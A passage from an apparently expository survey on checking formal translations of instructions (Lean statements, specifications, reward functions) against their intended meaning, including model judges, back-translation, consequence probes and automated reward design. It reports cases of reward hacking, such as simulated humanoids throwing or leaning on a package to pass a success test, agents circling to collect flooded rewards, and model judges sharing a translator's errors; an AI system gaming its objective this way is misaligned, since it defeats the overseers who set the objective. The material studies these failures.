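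They also had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, write the proofs. Under two of the four prompts, it produced valid proofs in both directions for more than 40 of 104 non-equivalent pairs. An automatic audit of the steps rejected all of these. Under the best prompt, the audit accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 266 for the search program. As with the compiler certificates described earlier, a powerful but untrusted program can do the searching as long as a separate check decides what to accept.

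Yu and colleagues chose a different relation, which compares assumptions with assumptions and conclusions with conclusions. For example, "if the floor is wet, the robot stops" is logically equivalent to "if the robot doesn't stop, the floor isn't wet". SemantEq's rules for rearranging logic allow this change, but the relation of Yu and colleagues doesn't, because it swaps the roles of assumption and conclusion. Their program also has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when it can prove neither that the statements match nor that they differ.

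For reward functions, the safe changes described earlier, positive scaling and potentials, play the part of the allowed steps.

None of these methods can detect an error in the reference itself. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of ProofNet's 371 reference statements in the current version of Lean. If a candidate contains the same mistake as its reference, SemantEq will accept it.

### Examples as partial references

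It is often easier to give a few examples of the right answer than to write a complete reference. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, uses examples to score specifications of programs. Let T be a set of pairs (i, o), where i is an input and o is the right output for it, and let φ be the specification. Then φ is *sound* with respect to T if it accepts every pair. To measure *completeness*, a tool alters the outputs and counts how many of the altered ones φ rejects:

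completeness = altered outputs that φ rejects / all altered outputs.

Both numbers are necessary. A specification that accepts everything is perfectly sound, but its completeness is 0.

The "common elements" specification described earlier accepts some wrong outputs, although reviewers had labelled it "strong". For the inputs [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right output is [4, 5]. The specification accepts this and rejects [6], but it also accepts [4], [5] and the empty list. Its completeness score was 0.6. The fix is to require that an element appears in the result *if and only if* it appears in both arrays.

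Lahiri's tool could process 64 of 153 specifications, with three examples for each and up to five altered outputs per example. Its scores agreed with human labels in most cases. The tool exposed at least two more specifications that reviewers had wrongly called strong. One specification, for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, accepted any number at least that large.

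Examples can also settle which reading of an instruction is right. GPT-4 read a request to remove duplicates as "keep one copy of each number", but the examples left out every number that appeared more than once, so the specification failed. Examples can also be wrong. Some correct specifications failed because people made mistakes when copying the examples from another programming language, such as entering the cube of 5 as 25.

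The completeness score also depends on which altered outputs the tool tries. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri adds that these should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. The 2024 tool changed numbers and list elements at random, so it could easily miss a misunderstanding that would be obvious to a person.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs and Test Oracles* (2026) applies a similar idea to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier checks the examples against the specification before the program runs. The paper reports that this check is effective at revealing incomplete specifications.

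### Maps in place of databases

When the translation is a reward function, environments take the place of databases. Running a query on a database gives a table of results, and the equivalent for a reward function is to work out the best route on a map under that reward.

Suppose the reference for the parcel robot is the reward with *w* = 7. The table compares it with six candidates on the three maps used earlier. In the small office, the only route to the desk is two steps long and crosses the wet patch. Each candidate changes one thing about the reference, as Zhong and colleagues changed one detail of a query.

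| Reward | Dry route open | Dry route blocked | Small office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, *w* = 7 | dry route | refuse | cross |
| *w* = 2 | cross | cross | cross |
| *w* = 5 | dry route | cross | cross |
| *w* = 20 | dry route | refuse | refuse |
| Delivery earns 20 | dry route | cross | cross |
| Steps cost nothing | dry route | cross | cross |
| Every number doubled | dry route | refuse | cross |

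Exact match would reject all six candidates, even the last, which only rescales the reference. A comparison on the open corridor alone would accept five, four of them wrong. The blocked corridor exposes three of those four, and the small office exposes the fourth, the penalty of 20. Testing on just these two maps would catch every faulty candidate in the table and accept the rescaled one.

Of the three maps, only the one with the blocked dry route separates *w* = 5 from *w* = 7. A search like SpotIt's could find such a map without anyone having to think of adding boxes. It could also find a corridor whose dry route takes 12 steps and so earns −2. Neither robot would take that route, but a robot with a penalty of 5 would cross the puddle for 1 point, while a robot with a penalty of 7 would not.

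Some users may not care about a difference that rarely shows up. Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) call two queries *weakly equivalent* if they will most likely give the same results in practice. In *Taming SQL Complexity*, they argue that this can be the better standard for business software, where rejecting a useful query may be worse than accepting a slightly wrong one. By this standard, 5 and 7 are equivalent in a building where people rarely leave boxes in the corridor. But an owner whose robot has a motor that isn't waterproof could lose it the first day somebody leaves a box there.

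If a candidate and the reference disagree on a map, experience with databases suggests examining the map before concluding that the candidate is wrong. Suppose the person who wrote the reference chose 5 and the translator produced 7. The comparison would mark 7 as wrong, although it is the right choice for an owner who meant "never". As with the patients who had two examinations, the comparison can find the case that matters but can't determine which answer is right.

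In practice, nobody will have written a reference reward for one owner's sentence, and a translator's score on other people's sentences is weak evidence about this translation. The owner could instead mark the right route on a few maps. A reward is then sound if the marked route is among the best on each map, and complete if every other route earns less. The second condition matters because a reward that gives 0 for everything meets the first, since all routes tie for best, but rules out nothing. Marks on the open map alone would leave 5 and 7 tied, so the owner would have to mark a blocked map as well.

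## Judging a translation against the original text

Without a reference, a person or model has to read both the sentence and the reward and decide whether they match. Most measurements of how well language models do this use mathematical statements that another model has translated into Lean, because experts can tell which of those translations are right.

### Translating back into English

In *back-translation*, a model that has not seen the original text puts the formal version into ordinary English, and a person or a second model compares the result with the original. The first model can't copy the original's wording, so a change in meaning should show up as a difference between the two English texts.

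In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) tested back-translation and other methods on more than 2,000 mathematical statements, each paired with a Lean version. They used fixed rules to introduce errors into a little over half of the Lean versions, for example by dropping a condition or swapping "for every" and "there is". They set each method to reject about 3% of the correct versions. At that setting, back-translation caught 58.9% of the faulty versions, but only 40% of the errors in which Lean treats a value as a different kind of object than the author meant.

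One of their examples suggests why the method misses so much. The original statement is "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" (the interval from 0 to 1, including its endpoints, is a compact set). A correct Lean version states that there is a point where the function is at least as large as at every other point. A faulty version states that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, because the two points can be the same, but in English the two versions differ in little more than word order.

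Another faulty version omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the theorem false. The English original doesn't mention that condition either, so a back-translation of the faulty version would match it almost word for word, while one of the correct version would seem to have added something. The method therefore favours literal translations, even where the author left a condition for the reader to infer. The formula G ¬wet ∧ F desk back-translates to "never touch the wet patch, and reach the desk at some time". This sounds like the parcel instruction, and neither text mentions boxes.

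A literal back-translation of a reward can also hide a wrong number. With *w* = 2, it would be "gain 10 points for delivering, lose 1 per step and lose 2 for crossing the wet patch". That sounds like a fair version of the instruction, but so would the same sentence with 7 in place of 2. To see the difference, the reader would have to work out the routes. It is better to have a computer do that first and then describe the robot's behaviour. "The robot crosses the wet floor even when the dry route is open" plainly contradicts the instruction, although such a description covers only the maps that somebody chose to try.

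### Asking a model for a verdict

A more direct method is to show a model both texts and ask whether they mean the same thing. Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *MathAtlas*, needed such a judge for a collection of about 52,000 theorems, definitions, proofs and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks. To choose one, they built MA-Align, a test of 200 definitions and statements that the model gpt-oss-120b had translated into Lean, with human labels of "aligned" or "misaligned". They picked the items to balance the two labels, so guessing would be right about half the time. The table shows how often four judges agreed with the labels, and how they did on two earlier collections of easier mathematics.

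| Judge | MA-Align definitions | MA-Align statements | ConsistencyCheck | CriticLeanBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompt with examples | 86% | 80% | 82.1% | 79.0% |
| CriticLean 32B, trained as a judge | 80% | 75% | 82.6% | 86.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with examples | 78% | 65% | 81.1% | 83.8% |
| CriticLean 14B, trained as a judge | 68% | 56% | 81.7% | 84.4% |

The smaller CriticLean model looks dependable on the earlier collections but is barely better than a coin toss on graduate-level statements. GPT-5.2 did best on MA-Align, though the MathAtlas examples in its prompt may have helped. Because GPT-5.2 was expensive, Patel and colleagues used CriticLean 32B to score translation systems on the full collection. Their main results, such as 9.8% of statements correct for the best system, therefore depend on a judge that was wrong on about a quarter of the statements in MA-Align.

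Agreement with human labels can also be misleading when most translations are bad. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 178 problems at postgraduate and research level. Coding agents translated the problems into Lean, and experts assessed the translations that Lean accepted as well-formed. A panel of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4) also judged each translation, with each model voting three times and the majority of the nine votes deciding. The panel agreed with the experts on 78.5% of the translations. But the experts found only 17.8% aligned with the original problem, so a judge that rejected every translation would have agreed with them on 82.2%.

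*Precision* is the share of accepted translations that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct translations that the judge accepts. The panel's precision was 23.5% and its recall 9.3%. These figures imply that it accepted 17 translations, including only 4 of the 43 correct ones. On ProofNet's easier exercises, the same panel agreed with the experts on 80% of a small model's translations. Since 80% of those translations were correct, accepting all of them would have matched the experts just as often.

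It is more informative to ask how much an acceptance should change the owner's mind. Let *a* be the probability that the judge accepts a faithful translation and *m* the probability that it accepts an unfaithful one. By Bayes' rule,

odds of faithfulness after acceptance = odds before × *a*/*m*.

On ShadowBench, the panel accepted 4 of the 43 right translations (*a* = 9.3%) and 13 of the 199 wrong ones (*m* = 6.5%). The ratio of *a* to *m* is 1.4, so an acceptance raises the chance that a translation is right from 17.8% to 23.5%.

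### Testing what the translation implies

A checker can also derive consequences from the translation and compare them with the text. For example, one theorem says that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there (a stronger kind of continuity). If a translator drops the word "closed", the theorem implies that 1/x is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1, which is false. The original doesn't imply this, so the checker can tell that the translation is wrong.

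Mohammad and Sheikh automate the search for such consequences:

1. A language model reads the original and writes *probes*, statements that should or should not follow from it.
2. A model translates the probes into Lean, and a program discards any that Lean rejects.
3. A prover spends up to 30 seconds on each probe, trying to establish whether the translation implies it or it implies the translation.
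4. A program compares the results with the predictions and calculates a score, which leads to acceptance, rejection or human review.

The tests need to run in both directions. A translation that adds to the original still implies everything the original implies, so checking only for that would miss the additions. Without the second direction, the method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.91 to 0.80.

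To make the probes target likely errors, a program damages the original by a fixed rule, such as dropping a condition, and the model writes probes that distinguish the damaged version from the original. With these probes, the method caught 89.6% of the faulty translations, compared with 63.3% for a model judge. This comparison somewhat favors the method, because the test faults belong to the same classes that the probes target. On 384 translations with natural errors, the method's agreement with experts was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model judge's agreement with experts was 0.58, and two experts agreed with each other at 0.81.

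If each probe has a probability α of exposing a fault, the probability that *k* independent probes all miss it is (1 − α)^*k*. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate α at 0.31 for errors in the kind of object. With 32 probes, fewer than one such error in 100,000 should escape, but the method caught only 66% of them. The formula assumes that every fault is equally likely to be exposed and that the prover always finishes. Some faults are probably missed by every probe the model writes, so more probes of the same kind won't find them.

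The method also has trouble with true theorems, for the same reason that 1 + 1 = 2 counted as "equivalent" to Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem about maximum values is in Lean's library, and the faulty version with the swapped word order is trivially true, so a good prover can derive each from the other. The faulty version therefore passes under the paper's own definition of faithfulness, which is provable equivalence to an accepted version. The method can catch it only if the prover fails to find a proof. Mohammad and Sheikh trace 63% of the false alarms on natural errors to proofs that didn't finish, and suggest using stronger provers. Stronger provers would remove false alarms, but would also let through more true statements that are wrong translations. A similar test by Han and colleagues matched expert judgments on 98.8% of translations, though it derived its consequences from a formal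 reference.

This is less of a problem for instructions to a robot, because whether a route satisfies a formula depends on the map. For the parcel robot, the probes could test whether it delivers and whether it stays off the wet patch, first with the dry route open and then with it blocked. The instruction requires both when the route is open, which rules out a penalty of 2. When the route is blocked, the requirement depends on how the instruction is read, and the model that writes the probes has to predict the answers. If the model interprets "don't" as "never", the test will reject a penalty of 5, and if it interprets "don't" as "avoid it if you can", the test will reject a penalty of 7.

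### Linking phrase to phrase

An owner who learns only that a translation is wrong still has to find the fault. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) has the judge link each part of the text to the part of the formal version that expresses it, and label each link faithful or unfaithful. A part on either side that has no counterpart can be linked to nothing. For example, such a link is unfaithful if the formula omits a condition in the text, but faithful if it omits a harmless remark. A single unfaithful link makes the whole translation unfaithful.

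The judge also receives the context. One exercise in a linear algebra textbook refers to a "vector space V" without specifying whether V is over the real or complex numbers. Earlier in the book, the author explains that it may be either. A Lean version in ProofNet allows only complex numbers, so it is unfaithful to that explanation, although it looks faithful to the exercise alone. The experts who built ProofNet had accepted this version, and others found the mistake only when they revised the collection.

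Four specialists spent about eight person-months on the resulting benchmark, FaithAlign, which has 460 items and 4,982 links, 750 of them unfaithful. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at finding defects, with an F1 score of 47.8%. It was much better at judging whole items, with an average accuracy of 93.1% over faithful and unfaithful items, because finding one defect is enough to reject a translation. Astra found every defect in 34.3% of the faulty items, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects.

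Models mostly missed defects because they never connected the relevant phrases, not because they misjudged the connection. On items with two defects, Astra found exactly one in 68% of cases. If it had found each defect independently, the figure would have been 48%, so it seems to search less thoroughly after finding one. An owner could fix the reported defect and run the check again, but averaged over the models, nearly two thirds of the defects went unfound in all three attempts.

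Feng and colleagues then withheld the context from 146 items. For 85 of these, the text alone was not enough to tell whether the translation was faithful, so the right answer was "undecidable". For each of the 85, they also wrote a second context that reversed the original verdict. Astra gave the following verdicts.

| What Astra saw | Faithful | Unfaithful | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context that makes the translation faithful | 96.9% | 3.1% | not offered |
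| Context that makes it unfaithful | 0% | 100% | not offered |
| No context | 25.5% | 46.3% | 28.2% |

Astra could judge either reading once somebody had stated it, but it usually didn't notice when nobody had. For 52 of the 85 items, it judged both full versions correctly but still gave a definite verdict every time it saw the item without context. A judge who sees "don't go over the wet floor" and a penalty of 5, but nothing about the motor, is missing context in the same way.

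Linking also suits formulas better than rewards. In G ¬wet ∧ F desk, each half expresses one part of the instruction, so a judge can assess the halves separately. In the reward, "don't go over the wet floor" links to the penalty, but the penalty's effect depends on the other terms, as in the earlier example of the doubled delivery reward. A judge who checks one link at a time would miss this. The one-point deduction per step has no counterpart in the instruction, but it affects the robot's behavior despite looking harmless. Without it, a robot with *w* = 7 would cross the wet floor whenever boxes block the dry route.

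### Judging objectives that a machine will optimise

In this research, the task most similar to reward translation is the translation of planning problems. A company describes a problem in words, such as how to serve all its customers at the lowest cost, and a model writes code that specifies the goal and the constraints. A program called a solver then uses the code to find the best plan. If the code omits a constraint, nothing stops the solver from returning a plan that breaks it.

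In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score how well such code matches the written problem. They had a language model write several programs for each problem and labelled a program right if its best value was within one part in a million of the known answer. They added more wrong programs by damaging right ones, then trained the small model to score right programs above wrong ones. On three collections, it ranked a random right program above a random wrong one 74%, 82% and 83% of the time. GPT-4.1 Nano, which had written the programs, did so 60%, 70% and 61% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

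These labels can count a wrong reward as right. If the wet patch lies on the longer of two routes, code that ignores the wet floor will find the same best route as code that forbids it, and the label will count both as right. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem with matching values. On 100 problems with reference formulations, they also compared the structure of the code and had people audit it, and their system still beat the strongest trained competitor. For the parcel robot, a judge would learn more from labels based on several maps than from labels based on one best score.

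When the objective is a set of tests, checking it means comparing the tests with the request. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trains coding models on tasks taken from changes to public software projects. The model reads an instruction, edits the code and earns a reward if the project's tests pass. Some of these instructions refer to private discussions that the model can't see. Some tests check a feature that the instruction doesn't mention, or pass only if the output contains a spelling mistake.

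To find such tasks, the team built a judge that reads the project's files and runs commands before answering two questions. The first is whether the instruction is clear enough to act on, and the judge's F1 score against human labels was between 91% and 95%, depending on the set-up. The second is whether the tests match the instruction. This was harder, with scores between 75% and 81%, because the judge has to work out what the tests require and mismatches are often subtle. It scored best on this question when it could also see the accepted solution, which doesn't exist for a new instruction.

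A model trained on tasks filtered with this judge did better than one trained without the filter on two of three standard collections of programming problems, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about equally well on the third, SWE-bench Verified. The judge also found many more faulty tasks among those that a model never solved than among those it usually solved, so some tasks that look difficult may just have the wrong tests. A developer with thousands of tasks can throw the doubtful ones away, but the robot's owner has only one instruction and would have to repair the reward.

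Code can check some requirements without a judge's opinion. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that turns each instruction into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the text contain the word 'dense'?" A judge model scores the response on each question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the method averages those scores. If the model that writes the checks is highly confident that code can answer a question exactly, it writes a short program, and the method averages the program's result with the judge's. Training favours whichever of two responses has the higher weighted total.

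The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and measured how often its responses met every requirement in the FollowBench collection. The rate rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. It rose less when they left out either the programs (73.8%) or the judge (73.6%). But a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions did better when trained without the programs (55.3% against 51.7%).

Code can also check the wrong thing precisely. One model, asked to translate a greeting into Spanish, produced a jumble of several languages. The program scored the output 100, while the checklist judge scored it 0. For the parcel robot, code can determine exactly whether a route enters the wet square. But the checklist is itself a translation of the instruction, and if it has no question about a blocked corridor, neither the code nor the judge will check for one.

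### When translator and judge make the same mistake

A judge is useful only if it tends to reject the translator's errors. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both to write translations and to give the final verdict on their meaning. They then compared the verdicts with human annotations. The test data included ProofNet, the competition problems of miniF2F, and e-SNLI, a set of explanations of everyday inferences. The table gives the ratio *a*/*m*, calculated from the published rates, for this judge and for the methods described earlier.

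| Check | Accepts faithful translations | Accepts unfaithful ones | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation (Mohammad and Sheikh) | 97% | 41% | 2.4 |
| One model judge (Mohammad and Sheikh) | 97% | 37% | 2.6 |
| Consequence tests (Mohammad and Sheikh) | 97% | 10% | 9.3 |
| Nine-vote panel, ShadowBench (Han and colleagues) | 9% | 7% | 1.4 |
| Nine-vote panel, ProofNet (Han and colleagues) | 89% | 56% | 1.6 |
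| Same model as translator, ProofNet (Xu and colleagues) | 97% | 72% | 1.3 |
| Same model as translator, e-SNLI (Xu and colleagues) | 84% | 39% | 2.1 |
| Same model as translator, miniF2F (Xu and colleagues) | 98% | 2% | 46 |

The same judge can be excellent on competition problems and nearly useless on textbook exercises. Determining how well it works on a given kind of material requires human labels from that kind of material, and such labels are scarce for robot instructions.

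The poor result on ProofNet may be due to a model judging its own work, and there is some evidence for this elsewhere. GPT-4.1 Nano was poor at ranking its own planning programs. When Zhou and colleagues had a model review its own code three times, it repaired 66.7% of the faults that stopped the code from running properly but only 21.4% of the faults in meaning. gpt-oss-120b, which wrote the translations in MA-Align, judged the statements there less accurately than two Qwen models that it had beaten on both earlier collections. However, it judged the definitions more accurately than they did, and MA-Align is small.

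Using a different model as the judge doesn't guarantee a different verdict. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini compare individual statements with their sources. It missed 73.3% of the unfaithful ones on ProofNet and 9.8% on miniF2F, a pattern similar to that of the translator's own model. Having GPT-5.4-mini also check whether the translation covered every claim in the source helped little, since this second check missed 92% of the unfaithful outputs that the first had missed. The second check was weak in general, so the figure doesn't prove that the two checks shared their mistakes, but an owner who counted them as two independent approvals would be badly misled.

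Suppose the translator and the judge both read "don't" in the parcel instruction as "if you can help it", but the owner means "never". The translator writes a penalty of 5, and the judge accepts it. The judge would have rejected a penalty of 7, which matches what the owner meant. For this owner, *a* is 0 and *m* is 1, so an acceptance shows that the reward is wrong. More votes from judges who misread the instruction in the same way would make the owner more confident in the wrong reward.

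False rejections can also do damage if the translator revises whatever the judge rejects. In the human-annotated part of e-SNLI, such revisions corrected 16% of the translations and spoiled 8%. One revision added the assumption that someone in the text was human. The source didn't say so, but the judge accepted the assumption because it was plausible.

The remedy is evidence that doesn't come from a model's reading of the text. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) uses the input and output examples that a user supplies with a request. In one task, a depot is a grid in which some cells contain walls, and a bomb clears one row and one column. The program has to decide whether one bomb can clear every wall and, if so, where to put it. The user's example is a depot with a single cell that contains a wall, and the answer is yes, at position (1, 1).

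Expecto has a language model write the specification from the top down, one piece at a time, and a solver checks each piece against the example. If the model writes that positions count from 0, the only valid position in a one-cell depot is (0, 0), which contradicts the user's answer. The solver can detect this before the model has formalised what the bomb clears, because it treats the missing piece as unknown and finds that no version of it would make the specification fit the example. The model then gets the error message and tries again. On programming problems, Expecto produced between 1.2 and 2.8 times as many correct specifications as systems that write the whole specification at once, though some of the gain probably comes from working in smaller pieces.

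The solver doesn't interpret text the way the model does, so a conflict it finds is independent evidence. But it can find conflicts only in what the example covers. If the model had swapped the limits on rows and columns, the one-cell depot would not have revealed the mistake, because both limits are 1. A two-by-three depot with the bomb in row 2, column 3 would have revealed it.

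## Training on the reward and examining the behaviour

Expecto compares a specification with one answer the user has worked out. A reward function allows a broader test, because a learning system can turn it into behaviour. An engineer trains a robot on a candidate reward, watches what it does, and revises the reward if the behaviour is wrong. If the parcel robot drives through the puddle while the dry route is open, its owner can see the fault without reading any code.

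Most people who design rewards already work this way. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were not as good as they could be.

### Automating trial and error

Several systems from 2023 used language models to write rewards. In *Language to Rewards*, one model describes the required motion by filling in a template, and another turns the description into calls to ready-made pieces of reward code. *Text2Reward* has a model write the code itself, trains a policy on it, and revises the code after a person comments on the policy's behaviour. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, its rewards worked about as well as expert-tuned code, or better.

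Eureka replaces the person's comments with numbers. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes 16 reward functions. The system trains a policy on each and scores it with a *fitness function*, such as whether the robot completed the task. It then gives GPT-4 the best reward function, its score, and a record of how the value of each reward term changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 more. After five rounds, the system has trained up to 80 policies. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, although the same fitness function both guided the search and scored the result.

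The fitness function is also a formal objective that someone has to write. Suppose the parcel robot's fitness function is the share of trips on which the parcel reaches the desk. A robot with *w* = 2 always delivers, while one with *w* = 7 does not deliver when boxes block the dry route. The search would therefore select 2 over 7, no matter how many rounds it ran.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system that doesn't need a human-written fitness function. A model writes three measures of success from the task description, as well as the rewards, and the system combines the measures' votes on the candidate rewards. Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. On average, both systems' rewards did worse than the simulator's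 default reward on every task. LEARN-Opt's best run beat the default on three tasks, but Cardenoso and Caarls used human-written measures to identify the best runs. A model that writes both the reward and the measures can also misread the instruction in the same way in both.

### A humanoid that threw the package

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a fitness score can miss. The instruction for a simulated humanoid was to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Humanoids trained on Eureka's rewards threw the package to the target instead. They still passed the benchmark's success test, which doesn't measure how the package gets there.

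The Reward Design Agent adds a model that looks at the behaviour. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, seven in this case, and writes eight candidate rewards. The system trains a policy on each candidate and records three runs. GPT-5 examines images from each run, scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains each score. The system keeps the candidate with the highest average score. GPT-5 may then reword one subtask before it revises the reward code. The process runs for five rounds.

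In one round, the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso and pushed it that way. GPT-5 gave the subtask "place both hands on the rear face of the box" a score of 0.5. It also noted that the humanoid could earn so much for moving the box forward that the reward for using its hands hardly mattered. It reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands, and changed the reward for forward motion to

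forward reward × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact),

where each contact score lies between 0 and 1. Previously, the humanoid could ignore its hands and still collect the forward reward. After the change, it earned almost nothing for moving the box unless both hands had a good contact score.

The table gives the averages for rewards from the two systems and for the rewards that came with the benchmarks.

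| Tasks | Source of reward | Alignment with the instruction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | People | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | People | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Looking at the behaviour made little difference on the short tabletop tasks, where there are fewer ways to reach the goal improperly. On the package task, success reached 1.0 within the first two rounds, while alignment was still 0.30. Alignment later rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. A search that stopped once the humanoid always succeeded would have kept the behaviour of leaning on the box.

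Lee and colleagues also added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time, on the package task and a charger-plugging task. Visual analysis raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the instruction into subtasks raised alignment only to 0.84, but raised success from 0.83 to 1.0.

### How far to trust the alignment score

GPT-4.1 produced the alignment scores by rating five videos of each trained policy four times each, from 1 ("completely incorrect") to 5 ("fully correct"). With three training runs, each task received 60 ratings. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 to reduce the bias that might arise if GPT-5 both revised the rewards and scored the results. But OpenAI made both models, and they may misinterpret an instruction or a video in the same way. The Reward Design Agent keeps the candidates that GPT-5 rates highly, while Eureka receives no such ratings. If the two models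 make similar mistakes, some of the agent's lead over Eureka comes from those mistakes. The thrown package is stronger evidence than the average scores because anyone can tell throwing from pushing.

The low scores of the human-written rewards are less informative. The humanoid benchmark had no written instructions until Lee and colleagues added them later, so its designers could not have fitted their rewards to that wording. The scale is also unclear. The paper describes dividing the ratings by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, but it reports 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task.

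GPT-5's judgements depend partly on the reward it is judging. Its prompt includes the value of every reward term at each step, with an instruction to use these values as evidence, so a badly written term can mislead it. For example, the hand-contact term in the revised code scores each hand by its distance from the middle of the box's rear face, without detecting touch. A hand that hovers 10 cm behind the middle gets about 0.60, while a palm pressed flat against the box 20 cm to one side gets about 0.36. Someone who reads the code can work this out in a few minutes, but might never notice it in a video. Training might reveal whether a humanoid would learn to exploit the error, which reading the code can't.

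### Common faults in generated rewards

Wang and colleagues give examples of the two common faults in their model's reward code, reward flooding and misread inputs. One function for the key-and-door world gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so fifty steps earned a full point. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time. In other functions, the model used the wrong number for an action or looked up a variable that didn't exist. Listing every action and variable in the prompt fixed the errors of this kind that a program can detect, and all the reward functions the researchers then evaluated passed an automatic validity check.

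To find faults, they trained an agent on each reward for 500 episodes and recorded the average reward and the success rate. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time, a program warned the model about possible flooding. The model could revise its code up to three times.

| Grid world | No added reward | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 (find a key, open a door, reach a goal) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
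| KeyCorridor (find a key along a corridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| LavaGap (reach a goal without touching lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| FourRooms (find a goal among four rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents already succeeded fairly often without the model's rewards and performed worse with them. Revising the rewards recovered only part of the lost performance.

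Part of the improvement in the first two worlds came from a list of common faults that the model was given when revising, rather than from examining the agents. When the model was given only the numbers and a request to do better, success fell to 68.6% in DoorKey and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. With the numbers and the general list, but no warnings about the particular reward, success reached 87.6% and 70.7%.

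Wang and colleagues then gave the list and full documentation to the model before its first attempt, and measured what revision added. They tested three models in two worlds. The changes ranged from a loss of 5.6 percentage points to a gain of 15.7, and none was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. Each comparison had only ten pairs of runs, so it could have missed a useful effect. Still, telling the model about common mistakes before it starts may provide much of the apparent benefit of revision with less work.

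### A bad reward or a bad learner

An agent can fail even under a good reward if it hasn't learned enough. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically Ranked Policy Alignment* criticises the standard practice of training on a reward and judging the result, because this doesn't distinguish a bad reward from insufficient learning.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with simulated robots that run or hop. These tasks have no test of success, so their program recorded a success rate of zero and warned about flooding in every round. The model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On the task with a one-legged hopping robot, the agents had needed more training rather than a new reward. Agents trained on revised rewards scored 525, while agents trained on the simulator's default reward for the same total number of episodes scored 882.

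Comparing the rewards for the bad behaviour and a good one can help to show whether the training or the reward is at fault. Suppose a robot with *w* = 7 crosses the puddle while the dry route is open. Crossing earns −1 and the dry route would have earned 2, so the robot has failed to find the higher-reward route, and more training may help. If a robot with *w* = 2 crosses, it earns 4, which is more than the 2 it would have earned on the dry route. More training would only make it cross more reliably, so the reward needs changing. This test requires an example of good behaviour, which is easy to draw on a map of a corridor but harder to produce for a humanoid.

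Sometimes no revision will help because the reward has the wrong form, as in the earlier task with two doors. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, argue that the same is true of some instructions about what order to do subtasks in or how to do them. They propose one reward for choosing the next subtask, which can depend on the previous one, and another for how the agent performs it. Lee and colleagues had a related problem with a humanoid that had to catch a basketball and throw it at a hoop. The reward for catching discouraged it from trying to throw, so they suggest giving the policy the current subtask as an input.

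### What the training runs cost and miss

A full search with the Reward Design Agent took 20 to 40 hours on a graphics processor for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 hours for a humanoid task. Most of that time goes to training a policy for each candidate reward. Using fewer candidates saves time but gives worse results. On the package and charger tasks, reducing the number per round from eight to one lowered success from 1.0 to 0.20.

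Someone who watches only a few videos can also miss occasional bad behaviour. If a policy does something unacceptable on one run in ten, the chance that none of three videos shows it is 0.9³, or 73%. The viewer would have to watch 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The runs also cover only the simulator's environments, so watching robots in an open corridor will never reveal a difference between penalties of 5 and 7. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, warn that repeated revision can tailor a reward to one learning algorithm or one version of the environment. Cardenoso and Caarls saw signs of this in their quadcopter and cabinet-opening tasks, where some rewards produced much better policies with the random seed used during the search than with new ones.

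### Comparing rankings without training on each candidate

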